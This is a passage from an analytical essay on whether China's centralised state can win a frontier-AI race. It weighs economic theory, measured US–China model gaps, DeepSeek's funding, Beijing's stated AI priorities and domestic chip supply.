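Forecasts about China should rely more on its own record and institutions. Jones and Olken found that autocratic leaders had the strongest effect where there were no political parties, and no effect where parties existed. This suggests that China's ruling party might limit how much depends on one man. But Blattman and colleagues write that Xi Jinping has systematically removed institutional checks on his power. If so, the range of plausible outcomes for China has probably widened in both directions.

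National growth is also an uncertain guide to how a single technology campaign will turn out. Growth reflects millions of decisions, many of which don't involve the leadership, whereas a campaign may depend on one decision. A forecaster would learn more from knowing how many teams are free to try different methods and whether the technology can succeed without the support of the whole country.

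## Whether AI development suits a state campaign

Each atomic bomb programme had one exact goal and one decisive test, but AI development consists of several tasks, and a government could be good at some and bad at others. The table rates five of these tasks, by rough judgement, on the features that mattered most in earlier campaigns.

| Task | How exact is the goal? | Is the path known? | How soon does failure show? | How much depends on local information? |
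|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | Very | In outline | Months on a production line, years for new machinery | A lot, inside the factory |
| Building power stations and data centres | Very | Yes | Soon if construction is late, later if customers stay away | Little for construction, more for choosing sites |
| Training models by a known recipe | Fairly | Mostly | Days to months | Some, within the engineering team |
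| Finding new methods | Vague | No | Often unclear for years | A great deal |
| Spreading AI through the economy | Vague | Differs for each user | Slowly | A great deal |

Building power stations and data centres is the part of AI development closest to what central governments have done well, but these facilities can sit idle if another input is in short supply. Qian points out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but the extra power cannot replace the advanced chips it lacks. A data centre without chips is like the machine in Weitzman's example that stands idle because it lacks a ball bearing.

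Chips also have an exact goal, which foreign companies have already reached. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of an AI conference in Shanghai, reports that Chinese practitioners put Huawei's AI chips about two generations behind the leading ones. It also reports that Chinese contacts thought the country was about five years from having its own usable EUV machines, which print the finest circuits. A ministry can pay for a chip factory, but much of what makes one work is knowledge that engineers elsewhere have never written down.

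When a training run goes wrong, the engineers usually notice quickly because the model stops improving. Research into new methods gives no such signal. A minister cannot tell whether a researcher who has found nothing for a year is wasting time or close to a discovery.

The spread of AI depends on millions of users. A firm at the Shanghai conference described free access to data on roughly 300 million patients a year. A government can order hospitals to share such records, but doctors still have to find out which predictions help them. Local officials may not promote AI use very strongly either. Graylin reports that their superiors judge them partly on jobs and social stability, so a mayor might welcome an AI company's new office but not software that replaces clerks.

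The fourth premise, that AI is a suitable goal for a campaign, therefore holds for only some tasks. Much of the disagreement is about which tasks matter most.

### Frey on exploration and Ding on adoption

Frey argues that central direction suits catching up better than pioneering, and Japan is part of his evidence. By 1980 its car workers were 17 per cent more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of its research spending went on improving processes. The close coordination behind this success became much less useful once the most important innovations moved to software. Japan was a democracy, so the example is evidence about coordination rather than autocracy.

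Frey thinks AI is now at a similar point. He notes that language models grew 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored about 5 per cent on ARC, a set of puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, while leaner methods scored over 20 per cent. That evidence is out of date, as the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, announced in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 per cent on the original version.

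How that happened partly supports Frey. The o3 model belongs to a line of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI introduced the line in September 2024. Since then, the best score on an index of ability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way. A new method made a large difference, as Frey would expect, but it came from a company that was already building very large models, and progress after that was steady.

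It is also unclear which country has the wider range of experiments. Frey worries about concentration in America too, where Nvidia supplied about 92 per cent of the specialised chips used for training. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. But the Chinese field may be narrowing. Graylin saw far fewer models on show in Shanghai than the year before, when there were a hundred or more.

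Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, accept that a party-state can mobilise enough resources for an isolated success such as Sputnik or DeepSeek. They argue that an industrial revolution needs a series of innovations that build on one another, and that this series depends on independent courts, investors willing to take risks and customers with money. Other Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, have since released strong models, so DeepSeek no longer looks isolated. But these companies have mostly followed American ones, and their success does not show that China could produce such a series of innovations by itself.

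In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power mainly by spreading "general-purpose technologies", such as electricity, through their whole economy, which takes decades. He thinks the race to invent things first gets too much attention. Around 1900 Germany led in chemicals, but the United States did more to spread machine-made, interchangeable parts across its industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American businesses made wider use of computers.

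If Ding is right, a government should train many competent engineers and connect universities to industry. A centralised state can do both, but its officials in the capital cannot work out how each factory should use AI. Ding also found that China ranks much lower at adopting technology than at inventing it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* takes the opposite view of China's prospects, arguing that China is most likely to dominate in applications because it is already strong in advanced manufacturing and can override objections about jobs or intellectual property. Guo and Xu reply that weak demand gives Chinese firms little reason to automate. Graylin found that text and general-assistant models earn little money inside China, although people there pay for AI-generated video. China may therefore do well with robots but badly with office software.

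Ding's history could also be a poor guide to AGI, because an AI that did most intellectual work might help people adopt it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it.

### The reply that AI is a spending problem

If better models came mainly from more chips and money, AI development would resemble building a dam more than making a scientific discovery, and would suit a state campaign better than Frey allows. Astral Codex Ten takes roughly this view, arguing that a model's quality depends mainly on the compute used to train it, and that new methods developed in either the United States or China soon spread to the other or get stolen. Guo and Xu, who are otherwise pessimistic about China, agree that American models kept improving as their developers scaled them up.

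This reply helps only a government that can get the chips. Guo and Xu put the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, a fivefold lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lead at about sixteenfold. Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb is that a country with a tenth of the compute should be one to two years behind. Yet 80,000 Hours finds that China's best models are only about six and a half months behind.

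Fast following probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a leading company spends 1 billion yuan on each of ten methods and only one works. It has spent 10 billion yuan, but a follower that learns which method worked can spend just 1 billion. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, may be an example. Epoch AI estimates that it scored 148 on the index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August, with about an eleventh of the training compute. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5's compute speculative.

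A state that follows the leaders still needs good hardware. Graylin reports that Chinese companies still train their best models largely on Nvidia chips that they reach through partners abroad. Distillation also has limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a test based on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, while Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 could not manage the hardest levels. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. A distilled model may learn to give good answers without learning how to solve the hardest problems.

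### How far behind the followers are

Many of the published measurements compare open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, whose developers control access. Epoch AI makes this comparison with its index, and its *Open-weight models* lists later results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), assesses individual Chinese models, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports one of its results.

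| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, many abilities | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, many abilities | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and American models, many abilities | 6 months |
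| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, many abilities | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Only the last row directly measures a national gap, because OpenAI and Google have also released open models and Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed. But the best recent open models have been Chinese, so the comparisons overlap considerably. None of them can cover models that companies have not let outsiders test.

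AISI warns that its results cover only hacking. Even within hacking, the lag depended on the test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's later figure comes from different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

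A gap in test scores is hard to convert into months. Epoch AI gives the average gap between open and closed models as both four months and 8 index points, but at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 attributes the difficulty to companies releasing models at intervals, which makes progress come in steps. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored between GPT-5 from August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November, so it was eight months behind if compared with GPT-5 and five if compared with Gemini 3 Pro.

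The choice of tests also affects how large the gap appears. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 roughly matched American models on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but fell behind on others. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes a Stanford report that says the gap has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. Such percentages can be misleading. Kimi K2.6 scored only about 4 per cent below OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week, but that difference amounts to nearly six months of progress on Epoch AI's index.

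The most reasonable estimate is that Chinese models have been about half a year behind American ones, perhaps somewhat more. A steady lag means they have been improving about as fast. The Soviet Union did much worse when it copied IBM's computers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks the gap could reach nine months as distillation and renting foreign chips become harder, but he treats Epoch AI's hacking figure as a measure of general ability.

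Half a year may not matter much to customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

### DeepSeek and the state

DeepSeek's history suggests that Chinese AI is not simply a state campaign. Liang Wenfeng financed the company through High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had used machine learning to trade shares and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before America restricted their export. He wanted the new laboratory to pursue AGI. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with a model that rivalled the best American ones. The company said training had cost about $6 million, a figure that left out earlier research and the cost of buying the chips. No ministry had chosen DeepSeek as a national champion, and a ministry looking for one in 2023 would probably have picked a larger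 company.

The state bought a stake later, when DeepSeek raised more than $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round in June 2026. According to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, the government's AI fund had at one point planned to lead the round but put in only about $150 million. At a valuation above $50 billion, that buys at most about 0.3 per cent of the company. Liang, who had owned nearly 90 per cent, invested around $3 billion himself and kept control.

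The state did get better terms than other investors. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that the state fund invested directly and could vote, while the others had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages and got no voting rights. In October DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* says some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions took part, so the state's share has probably grown.

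This money could help DeepSeek do research that takes years to produce results. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang repeatedly told investors he was still committed to AGI. Ordinary investors might lose patience with that goal. State favour may also bring scarce domestic chips and access to senior officials, which Graylin says companies often consider the most valuable help a local government can give.

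The main financial danger is a soft budget constraint, where a company expects the state to rescue it and so has less reason to abandon a method that isn't working. Graylin writes that DeepSeek has no conventional business model and that its valuation depends partly on expected state support. State ownership can also put off foreign customers, who provide a growing share of Chinese AI companies' income.

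Political favour also brings obligations. DeepSeek has helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to powerful models, and it reportedly had trouble with Huawei's chips in its own training. Engineers who spend months on this have less time for research. Frey warns that even innovative firms are vulnerable without strong political connections, because the law protects them poorly. DeepSeek may therefore have been unable to stay independent of the state once it became important.

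It is too early to tell whether state favour has made DeepSeek worse. The company briefly matched the best American model in early 2025 and was about eight months behind by April 2026, but it fell behind before the state bought its stake. Official attention and America's growing advantage in chips may have contributed. Z.ai took money from several city governments in 2025, and its GLM-5.2 later did better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on AISI's tests. State money evidently does not prevent a company from making good models, at least at first.

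### Whether AI has a threshold

The case for central command also depends on whether the benefits of AI rise smoothly or jump at some point, because in Weitzman's model orders have the advantage when falling just short of a target does great harm. If the benefits rise smoothly, a country seven months behind gets each new benefit seven months late. That delay matters, but it hardly justifies putting the whole economy under orders. China could follow at a distance and concentrate on using AI well, the "fast follow" strategy that Astral Codex Ten attributes to it.

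This strategy would be much riskier if AI research sped up sharply once AI systems crossed a threshold of capability. If the speed-up were tenfold, a country that crossed the threshold seven months after its rival would by then be almost six years behind at today's pace of progress. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that a lag of a year or two would matter little for most uses of AI, but could outweigh China's advantage in drones and robots if America were first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

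However, a threshold justifies orders only if the centre knows roughly where it is. Suppose that reaching it is worth 1,000 billion yuan and that anything less is worth nothing. If the leadership knows that this takes exactly 100 data centres, an order for 100 makes sense, because 99 would be useless. If the number could equally well be anything from 1 to 100, each extra data centre raises the chance of success by 1 percentage point and so adds 10 billion yuan of expected benefit, whether it is the twentieth or the eightieth. The expected benefit rises smoothly even though the actual benefit jumps at the threshold, so Weitzman's argument for orders no longer applies.

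Nobody knows where such a threshold would be, or whether there is one. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and none had a clear answer. According to Graylin, Chinese laboratories usually describe AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. That sounds more like a gradual process than a single threshold.

A central government could still help if the decisive step needed more chips than any one company had, because it could take computing power from Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the start-ups and give it all to one team. But a country that wanted to cross the threshold first could no longer wait for others to show which method worked. Its leadership would have to choose the method and the team itself, and in 2023 it would probably not have chosen DeepSeek.

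## Whether China's leadership has made frontier AI its priority

China's leaders call AI a strategic technology, but they could have at least four priorities. They may want to get factories, hospitals and schools to use AI widely, stop depending on foreign technology, protect the Communist Party's control, or build AGI.

Cases where these four priorities conflicted reveal more about which matters most than spending on AI does, because a new data centre could serve all four. After the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing limited imports to favour domestic chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The imported chips would have helped Chinese laboratories train better models, so in this case Beijing put self-sufficiency ahead of speed. Political control also slowed the search company Baidu, which demonstrated its Ernie chatbot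 in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and license it for the public, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

In both cases the leadership accepted slower progress in order to pursue another goal. These choices are stronger evidence of its priorities than any speech, but neither shows what the leadership would do if it thought AGI was close.

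### A phrase with two translations

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan uses the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task but need not do them as well as a person.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, cites the term "general artificial intelligence" as evidence that the leadership had AGI in view from the start. The full phrase, "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", sounds more like a research topic than a national goal. But Johnson writes later in the article that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to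 Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, considers "general-purpose AI" the safe translation of the term as used in 2017.

The term came up again in April 2023, when the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier, so the leaders may simply have meant language models. ChinaTalk reports that a *People's Daily* article published soon afterwards contrasted the term with specialised AI and said the technology was at an early stage.

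The five-year plan of March 2026 calls for China to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in Qian's translation. The next sentence deals separately with "general-purpose large models", using a different Chinese term. The planners would have had little reason to list the two separately if they meant the same thing. Qian therefore thinks the term translated as AGI can no longer be dismissed as meaning general-purpose AI, but calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and the word "explore" does not commit anyone to a date or a budget.

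### Plans and speeches since 2025

In April 2025 Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI. Johnson emphasises that Xi told his colleagues to seize the opportunity and win the advantage, and called for advances in basic theory. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) emphasises the headline in which the state broadcaster called for self-reliance and an "application-oriented approach". Xi also wanted companies to lead the work and help modernise traditional industries. Johnson describes the session as a tacit endorsement of AGI, since it came soon after DeepSeek's success, but the passages he quotes fit the other priorities at least as well.

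China's leaders had at least heard about AGI from someone who took it seriously. Qian notes that Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed them, thinks a machine must be able to cope with its physical surroundings and with people, as well as process data, to count as AGI.

The AI Plus initiative followed in August 2025, covering science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The Ukrainian site ITnews gives its adoption targets as 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. According to Particle.news' *China's Draft Five-Year Plan Elevates 'AI‑Plus' and Shifts Focus to Large‑Scale Deployment*, the 2030 target applies to new intelligent devices, AI agents and related applications. This is narrower than the 90 per cent of the economy that VandeHei (2026) describes in *Inside China's mind on AI*.

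The government has not explained how it will measure adoption, according to the Greek news site Enikos's summary of *New York Times* reporting. Suppose a province has 100 factories with ten production lines each, and 80 of them install AI on one line. Adoption is 80 per cent if officials count factories and 8 per cent if they count lines, and officials who want promotion will presumably count factories. The targets are still good evidence of what the leadership wants, because they give officials a number and a date to meet, whereas the national plans set neither for AGI.

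According to VandeHei, the 2026 five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous one, and has a chapter on computing power. The count is weak evidence of which use of AI comes first. ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026) reports that the Party's Central Committee, in its recommendations for the plan, named quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI (AI that acts through robots or other machines) and 6G as new drivers of growth. AGI was not among them. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, sums up the approach as self-reliance, diffusion "and a lot of hype".

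In September 2026 two government bodies issued a separate plan for the electronics industry. The Romanian site CursDeGuvernare reports a target of more than 30 trillion yuan in revenue by 2030 and measures to develop advanced processors, memory chips and humanoid robots. Chips based on the open standard RISC-V are meant to reduce dependence on Western technology. The plan also promises a large increase in computing power, which could serve AGI, but is mostly about self-sufficiency and products people can buy.

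Xi's remarks in early 2026 follow the same pattern. In January, according to the Romanian site HotNews.ro, he compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and warned that it must not "escape control". Those three earlier technologies changed the world by spreading through the economy. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* reports that he also called for a "whole-of-nation" effort but told provinces not to spend recklessly.

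On 9 February Xi visited a technology park in Beijing, where he saw robotic hands thread a needle. Enikos reports that he urged his audience to make full use of China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. Xi, who sets China's priorities, was claiming that a centralised state can force them through, but he did not single out AGI as the undertaking to concentrate on. China Policy's *Xi signals shift in PRC's innovation approach* explains that Xi's first visit each year serves as a political signal, and that Xinhua interpreted this one as a signal about technological self-reliance.

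The security minister, Chen Yixin, published a long article on AI in September. Cowhig (2026) translates part of it in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition. He wants China to mobilise nationwide resources, rely on itself and focus on applications, with security as the "baseline requirement". Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that he worried most that "hostile forces" could use AI to spread rumours and divide society. A security minister would probably stress such threats whatever the leadership's priorities were, so the article is better evidence that AI must not undermine political control than that political control is the purpose of developing AI.

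### What the spending shows

Comparisons of Chinese and American spending often set several years of state money against one year of private money, or a broad programme against a narrow one.

| What is compared | China | United States | Is it a fair comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies' AI spending, 2026 | About $89 billion | $650 billion by four companies | Fairly, though definitions may differ |
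| One company's investment per year | Alibaba, $17.5 billion planned for 2025–27 | Amazon, $77.8 billion in 2024 | Roughly, but Amazon's figure includes warehouses |
| A large AI programme, per year | Bank of China, $28 billion | Stargate, $100 billion intended | No, because the Chinese money also covers robotics and new materials |
| Investment in AI companies | $184 billion from state funds, 2000–2023 | $285 billion from private investors, 2025 | No, because the periods and types of investor differ |

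American companies outspend Chinese ones by about seven to one in the top row, which uses figures from CursDeGuvernare and Brookings. The real gap is probably larger, because the American figure covers only Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and all four have since raised their spending plans. The figures for Alibaba, Amazon, the Bank of China and Stargate (a data-centre project led by OpenAI) come from ChinaTalk, and those for investment in AI companies come from Enikos.

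The Chinese state could afford to close much of this gap. Matching the four American companies would take another $560 billion or so a year, a little under 3 per cent of China's GDP. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimate that all Chinese industrial policy costs about 4 per cent of GDP. But much of the extra money could not buy the chips, so a decision not to spend it would not show a lack of interest in AGI. How China uses the chips it has is better evidence. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, but they went to many small data centres, some of which stood partly idle. The industry ministry ran a funding round for AGI projects that aimed at data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

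### The case that AGI is central

Johnson's best argument is that Beijing can pursue both AGI and the wide use of AI. Better models are more useful to factories and hospitals, and income from those customers can pay for research. Wide use also gives the Party a success to show the public while it waits for AGI. On this view, a speech about tractors and hospitals is not evidence against an interest in AGI.

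He also shows that official support for AGI began before ChatGPT. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city issued measures to pool computing power and "explore new paths" to AGI, and Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI. Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a programme that divided AGI into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

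More recent events support his case. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report in Mint, Beijing was alarmed when Anthropic released Mythos, an AI system that finds security flaws by itself, and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Z.ai said in August 2026 that it had matched Mythos. In July, its co-founder Tang Jie had told employees that the company would spend two years working on AI that improves itself. China's internet regulator has also warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with people for control, so at least some officials take that possibility seriously.

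Johnson treats language models in factories, software agents and companies built around AI as signs of an AGI policy, which weakens his argument because a government interested only in productivity would want all of them too. Local programmes are not strong evidence either, since Chinese officials often add fashionable technologies to their plans. ChinaTalk points out that the industry ministry grouped AGI with the metaverse.

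### The case that adoption comes first

RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) finds that Chinese discussion of AI is less abstract than American discussion and concentrates on economic uses. Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries, so it has good reason to care most about adoption. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* likewise describes a policy built around long-term development goals.

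Adoption also appeals to Beijing because China's population has fallen for four years in a row and the country needs machines to replace retiring workers. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer argue in *Embodied AI* (2025) that Beijing expects AI dominance to come from systems that can operate by themselves in the physical world. Many Chinese scientists also think a machine must learn from acting in the world to reach AGI. Robots could therefore let Beijing pursue adoption and AGI at once, although Qian thinks officials who support robotics are mostly concerned about the shrinking workforce.

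In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic on whether China was racing to AGI, and judged the sceptic's case stronger. It found no central push or "moonshot". An earlier national AI "megaproject" had turned out to be $300 million spread over dozens of small research projects. Parts of the debate are now out of date. The sceptic noted that no major Chinese start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, apart from DeepSeek, whose value was unknown. In June 2026 investors valued DeepSeek at more than $50 billion. But private investors supplied most of the funding, and there is still no public sign of a national AGI project.

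Chinese companies may still be pursuing frontier AI without such a project. Qian warns against judging their work by how often they mention AGI or self-improvement. In February 2026 the start-up MiniMax, which many Chinese competitors regard as purely commercial, claimed that AI wrote 80 per cent of its new code. Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. An American laboratory might have presented either result as a step towards AI that builds better AI, but the institute linked its work to the AI Plus targets.

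The fifth premise is therefore true of AI in general but probably not of AGI. The leadership has clearly chosen wide use of AI and self-sufficiency, subject to political control. It treats AGI as a possibility worth exploring and leaves most of that work to companies.

### Gwern's argument about approval from the top

*Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reproduces the pseudonymous American essayist Gwern's explanation, from November 2024, of why China was not racing. Drawing on the impressions of Steve Hsu, an American physicist who had recently visited China, Gwern argued that Chinese science rewards safe work that others will cite, and is excellent at following up a result once the government has set a clear target. On this account, nobody will risk a billion dollars on a single training run without enthusiastic endorsement from China's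 top leaders, who have other worries, such as chips, Taiwan and the ageing population, and assume that China can catch up later.

An invented example shows why endorsement might matter. A manager at a state-owned company could spend 10 billion yuan on a training run with a 40 per cent chance of earning 40 billion. The expected return is 16 billion, so the attempt is worthwhile for the country. But the manager gets only a promotion if it works and loses his career if it doesn't. If he minds the disgrace four times as much as he values the promotion, he needs an 80 per cent chance of success before he will go ahead. If the leader has publicly backed the project, he may mind failure only half as much as he values the promotion. He then needs only a one-in-three chance, so 40 per cent is enough for him to go ahead.

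A commenter on Larks's post objected that Gwern had misrepresented Hsu, and quoted the transcript of Hsu's podcast. In it, Hsu spoke of "quiet confidence", but he also described national plans to build data centres and produce the chips for them, and said that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI. Hsu later clarified that government and industry were coordinating to stay at the frontier. He added that fewer people in China expected AI to bring doom or a sudden transformation, "certainly not in the top govt positions".

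The objection is fair, because Gwern presented confidence backed by plans as something close to indifference. But Hsu's clarification supports a weaker version of the argument, in which the state invests heavily in AI without anyone at the top betting on AGI. The incentive problem applies better to managers who need approval than to founders with their own money, such as Liang Wenfeng, who started DeepSeek without waiting for Beijing's approval. Alibaba's plan to invest 380 billion yuan over three years, with AGI as its stated ultimate goal, is harder to interpret because it came in the same month that Xi met leading technology executives, who may well have taken the meeting as permission.

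In *The State of Chinese AI*, Gwern also made what he called an "extreme bear case" against Chinese AI and invited readers to check it later.

| Date of test | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Did the latest result that everybody was rushing to imitate come from China? | Arguably yes, with DeepSeek's reasoning model |
| November 2025 | Was the world's best AI data centre in China? | No |
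| May 2026 | Was a Chinese model clearly the best for the hardest tasks? | No |

He did well on two of the three questions, and his prediction that China would stay about six months behind has held up well. But the questions were a weak test, because the last two would count against him only if China had overtaken the United States. He was wrong about demand, which he expected to stay weak because cheap Chinese models would be useful for only a few things. VandeHei reports that Chinese companies now make five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026. One reader in the forum discussion *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* pointed out that people had expected a secretive Manhattan Project and got models anybody could download.

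### What a sudden change of mind could achieve

If Gwern is right that the need for approval from the top holds back large bets, China's position could change quickly. Gwern's *'Winning' AI Arms Races* describes an imagined scenario in which an American company builds AGI, Xi realises he has made a terrible mistake, and the Party declares a national emergency. His point is that an American victory, meant to win a race with China, might instead start one.

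Within weeks, the leadership could tell the laboratories to share their methods and send their best engineers to one project. It could also guarantee the project electricity and money and exempt it from licensing rules. Banks and state companies would then stop worrying about being blamed if it failed. The response to Mythos suggests that companies act quickly on a clear demand from Beijing, although the claim that Z.ai matched Mythos comes from Z.ai itself.

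Pooling China's computing power could give a single Chinese project as much as a leading American company, even though the United States has far more in total. Guo and Xu estimate that the United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China has 15 per cent. If five American companies shared the American total equally, each would have 15 per cent, the same as a Chinese project using every chip in the country. The Chinese project could even have more for training, since the American company would need many of its chips to serve customers.

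In practice the project would get much less than that. Chips in a thousand separate buildings cannot easily train one model, because they have to exchange data constantly. RAND describes a national network meant to pool computing resources across data centres, which suits many small jobs better than one large training run. Moving the chips to one place would mean building a new site and making different types of hardware work as one system. Gwern thought Elon Musk could build a cluster of 100,000 chips within a year or so, but Musk could order identical new ones from Nvidia. The chips would also have to be taken from their current users. A report cited by CursDeGuvernare forecasts that running models for users will take up 80 per cent of China's computing market by 2029, so the leadership would have to give up some of the wide use of AI that it has spent years promoting.

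Even in an emergency, China could not quickly produce the machines that print the finest circuits or gain the experience needed to run them. Its leadership would also still have to work out which research method to back. An American success would help them choose, but copying it could still take years, as it took the Soviet Union years to copy the American atomic bomb.

Xi might also change his mind late, because somebody would have to tell him that his strategy had been wrong, and Gwern doubts that anyone would want to. He would hear about a headline-making American breakthrough anyway, but a quieter warning from a Chinese laboratory might not reach him.

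### Signs that priorities had changed

ChinaTalk suggests watching for the government or major investors to centralise resources sharply while changing their public tone. The conflicts between the four priorities point to more specific signs.

| Sign of a turn towards AGI | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AGI gets a deadline, a budget and an official in charge | The five-year plan only tells people to explore it |
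| The state moves chips from several companies to one team | No public sign |
| Beijing lets laboratories buy all the foreign chips they can get | It has restricted imports to protect domestic chipmakers |
| Regulators exempt the most capable models from licensing and censorship rules | The planning agency promises stronger regulation |
| Leading laboratories stop releasing their models | Most still release them, though Alibaba keeps some of its strongest closed |
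| Leading researchers stop publishing or travelling | DeepSeek reportedly restricted some employees' travel in 2025 |

None of these signs would be conclusive alone. A company might stop releasing its models because it wants to charge for them, and travel restrictions may only mean that officials fear spies or poaching. Several within a few months would be much more worrying, especially if chips were being moved as well.

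Official news since October 2026 suggests that the priority is adoption. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that the planning agency promised to deepen AI Plus at a press conference on 3 November. The People's Daily reported that the agency also claimed there that China led the world in the speed and scale of AI use. By December the agency said that adoption in key industries was above 80 per cent. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that the next projects will prioritise mining, work at heights and disaster response, and that China has set up more than 30 national bases for testing AI applications. The October investment in DeepSeek by state-backed institutions is better evidence of an interest in AGI, but the investors may simply have wanted to own part of a successful company.

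The planning agency is responsible for adoption, so its press conferences would probably sound much the same even if China had a secret AGI project. China did not announce its atomic bomb programme either. But a halt in publication can reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. A secret AGI project would also need an enormous data centre and power supply, which would be difficult to hide from satellites.

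## China's campaign for domestic AI chips and computing power

China's government faces a choice between fast foreign chips and slower domestic ones. In November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips sat in Hong Kong warehouses because Beijing would not approve large shipments to the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip, but no Chinese company makes one that matches it for training AI models. The stored chips could in theory do about two-thirds as much computing as a year's output of AI chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of them.

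### Why Chinese companies prefer Nvidia

An AI chip does its calculations in a logic part and stores the model and its data in memory beside it. If the memory is slow, the logic part spends much of its time waiting for data. The best chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips connected to the logic part by thousands of tiny wires.

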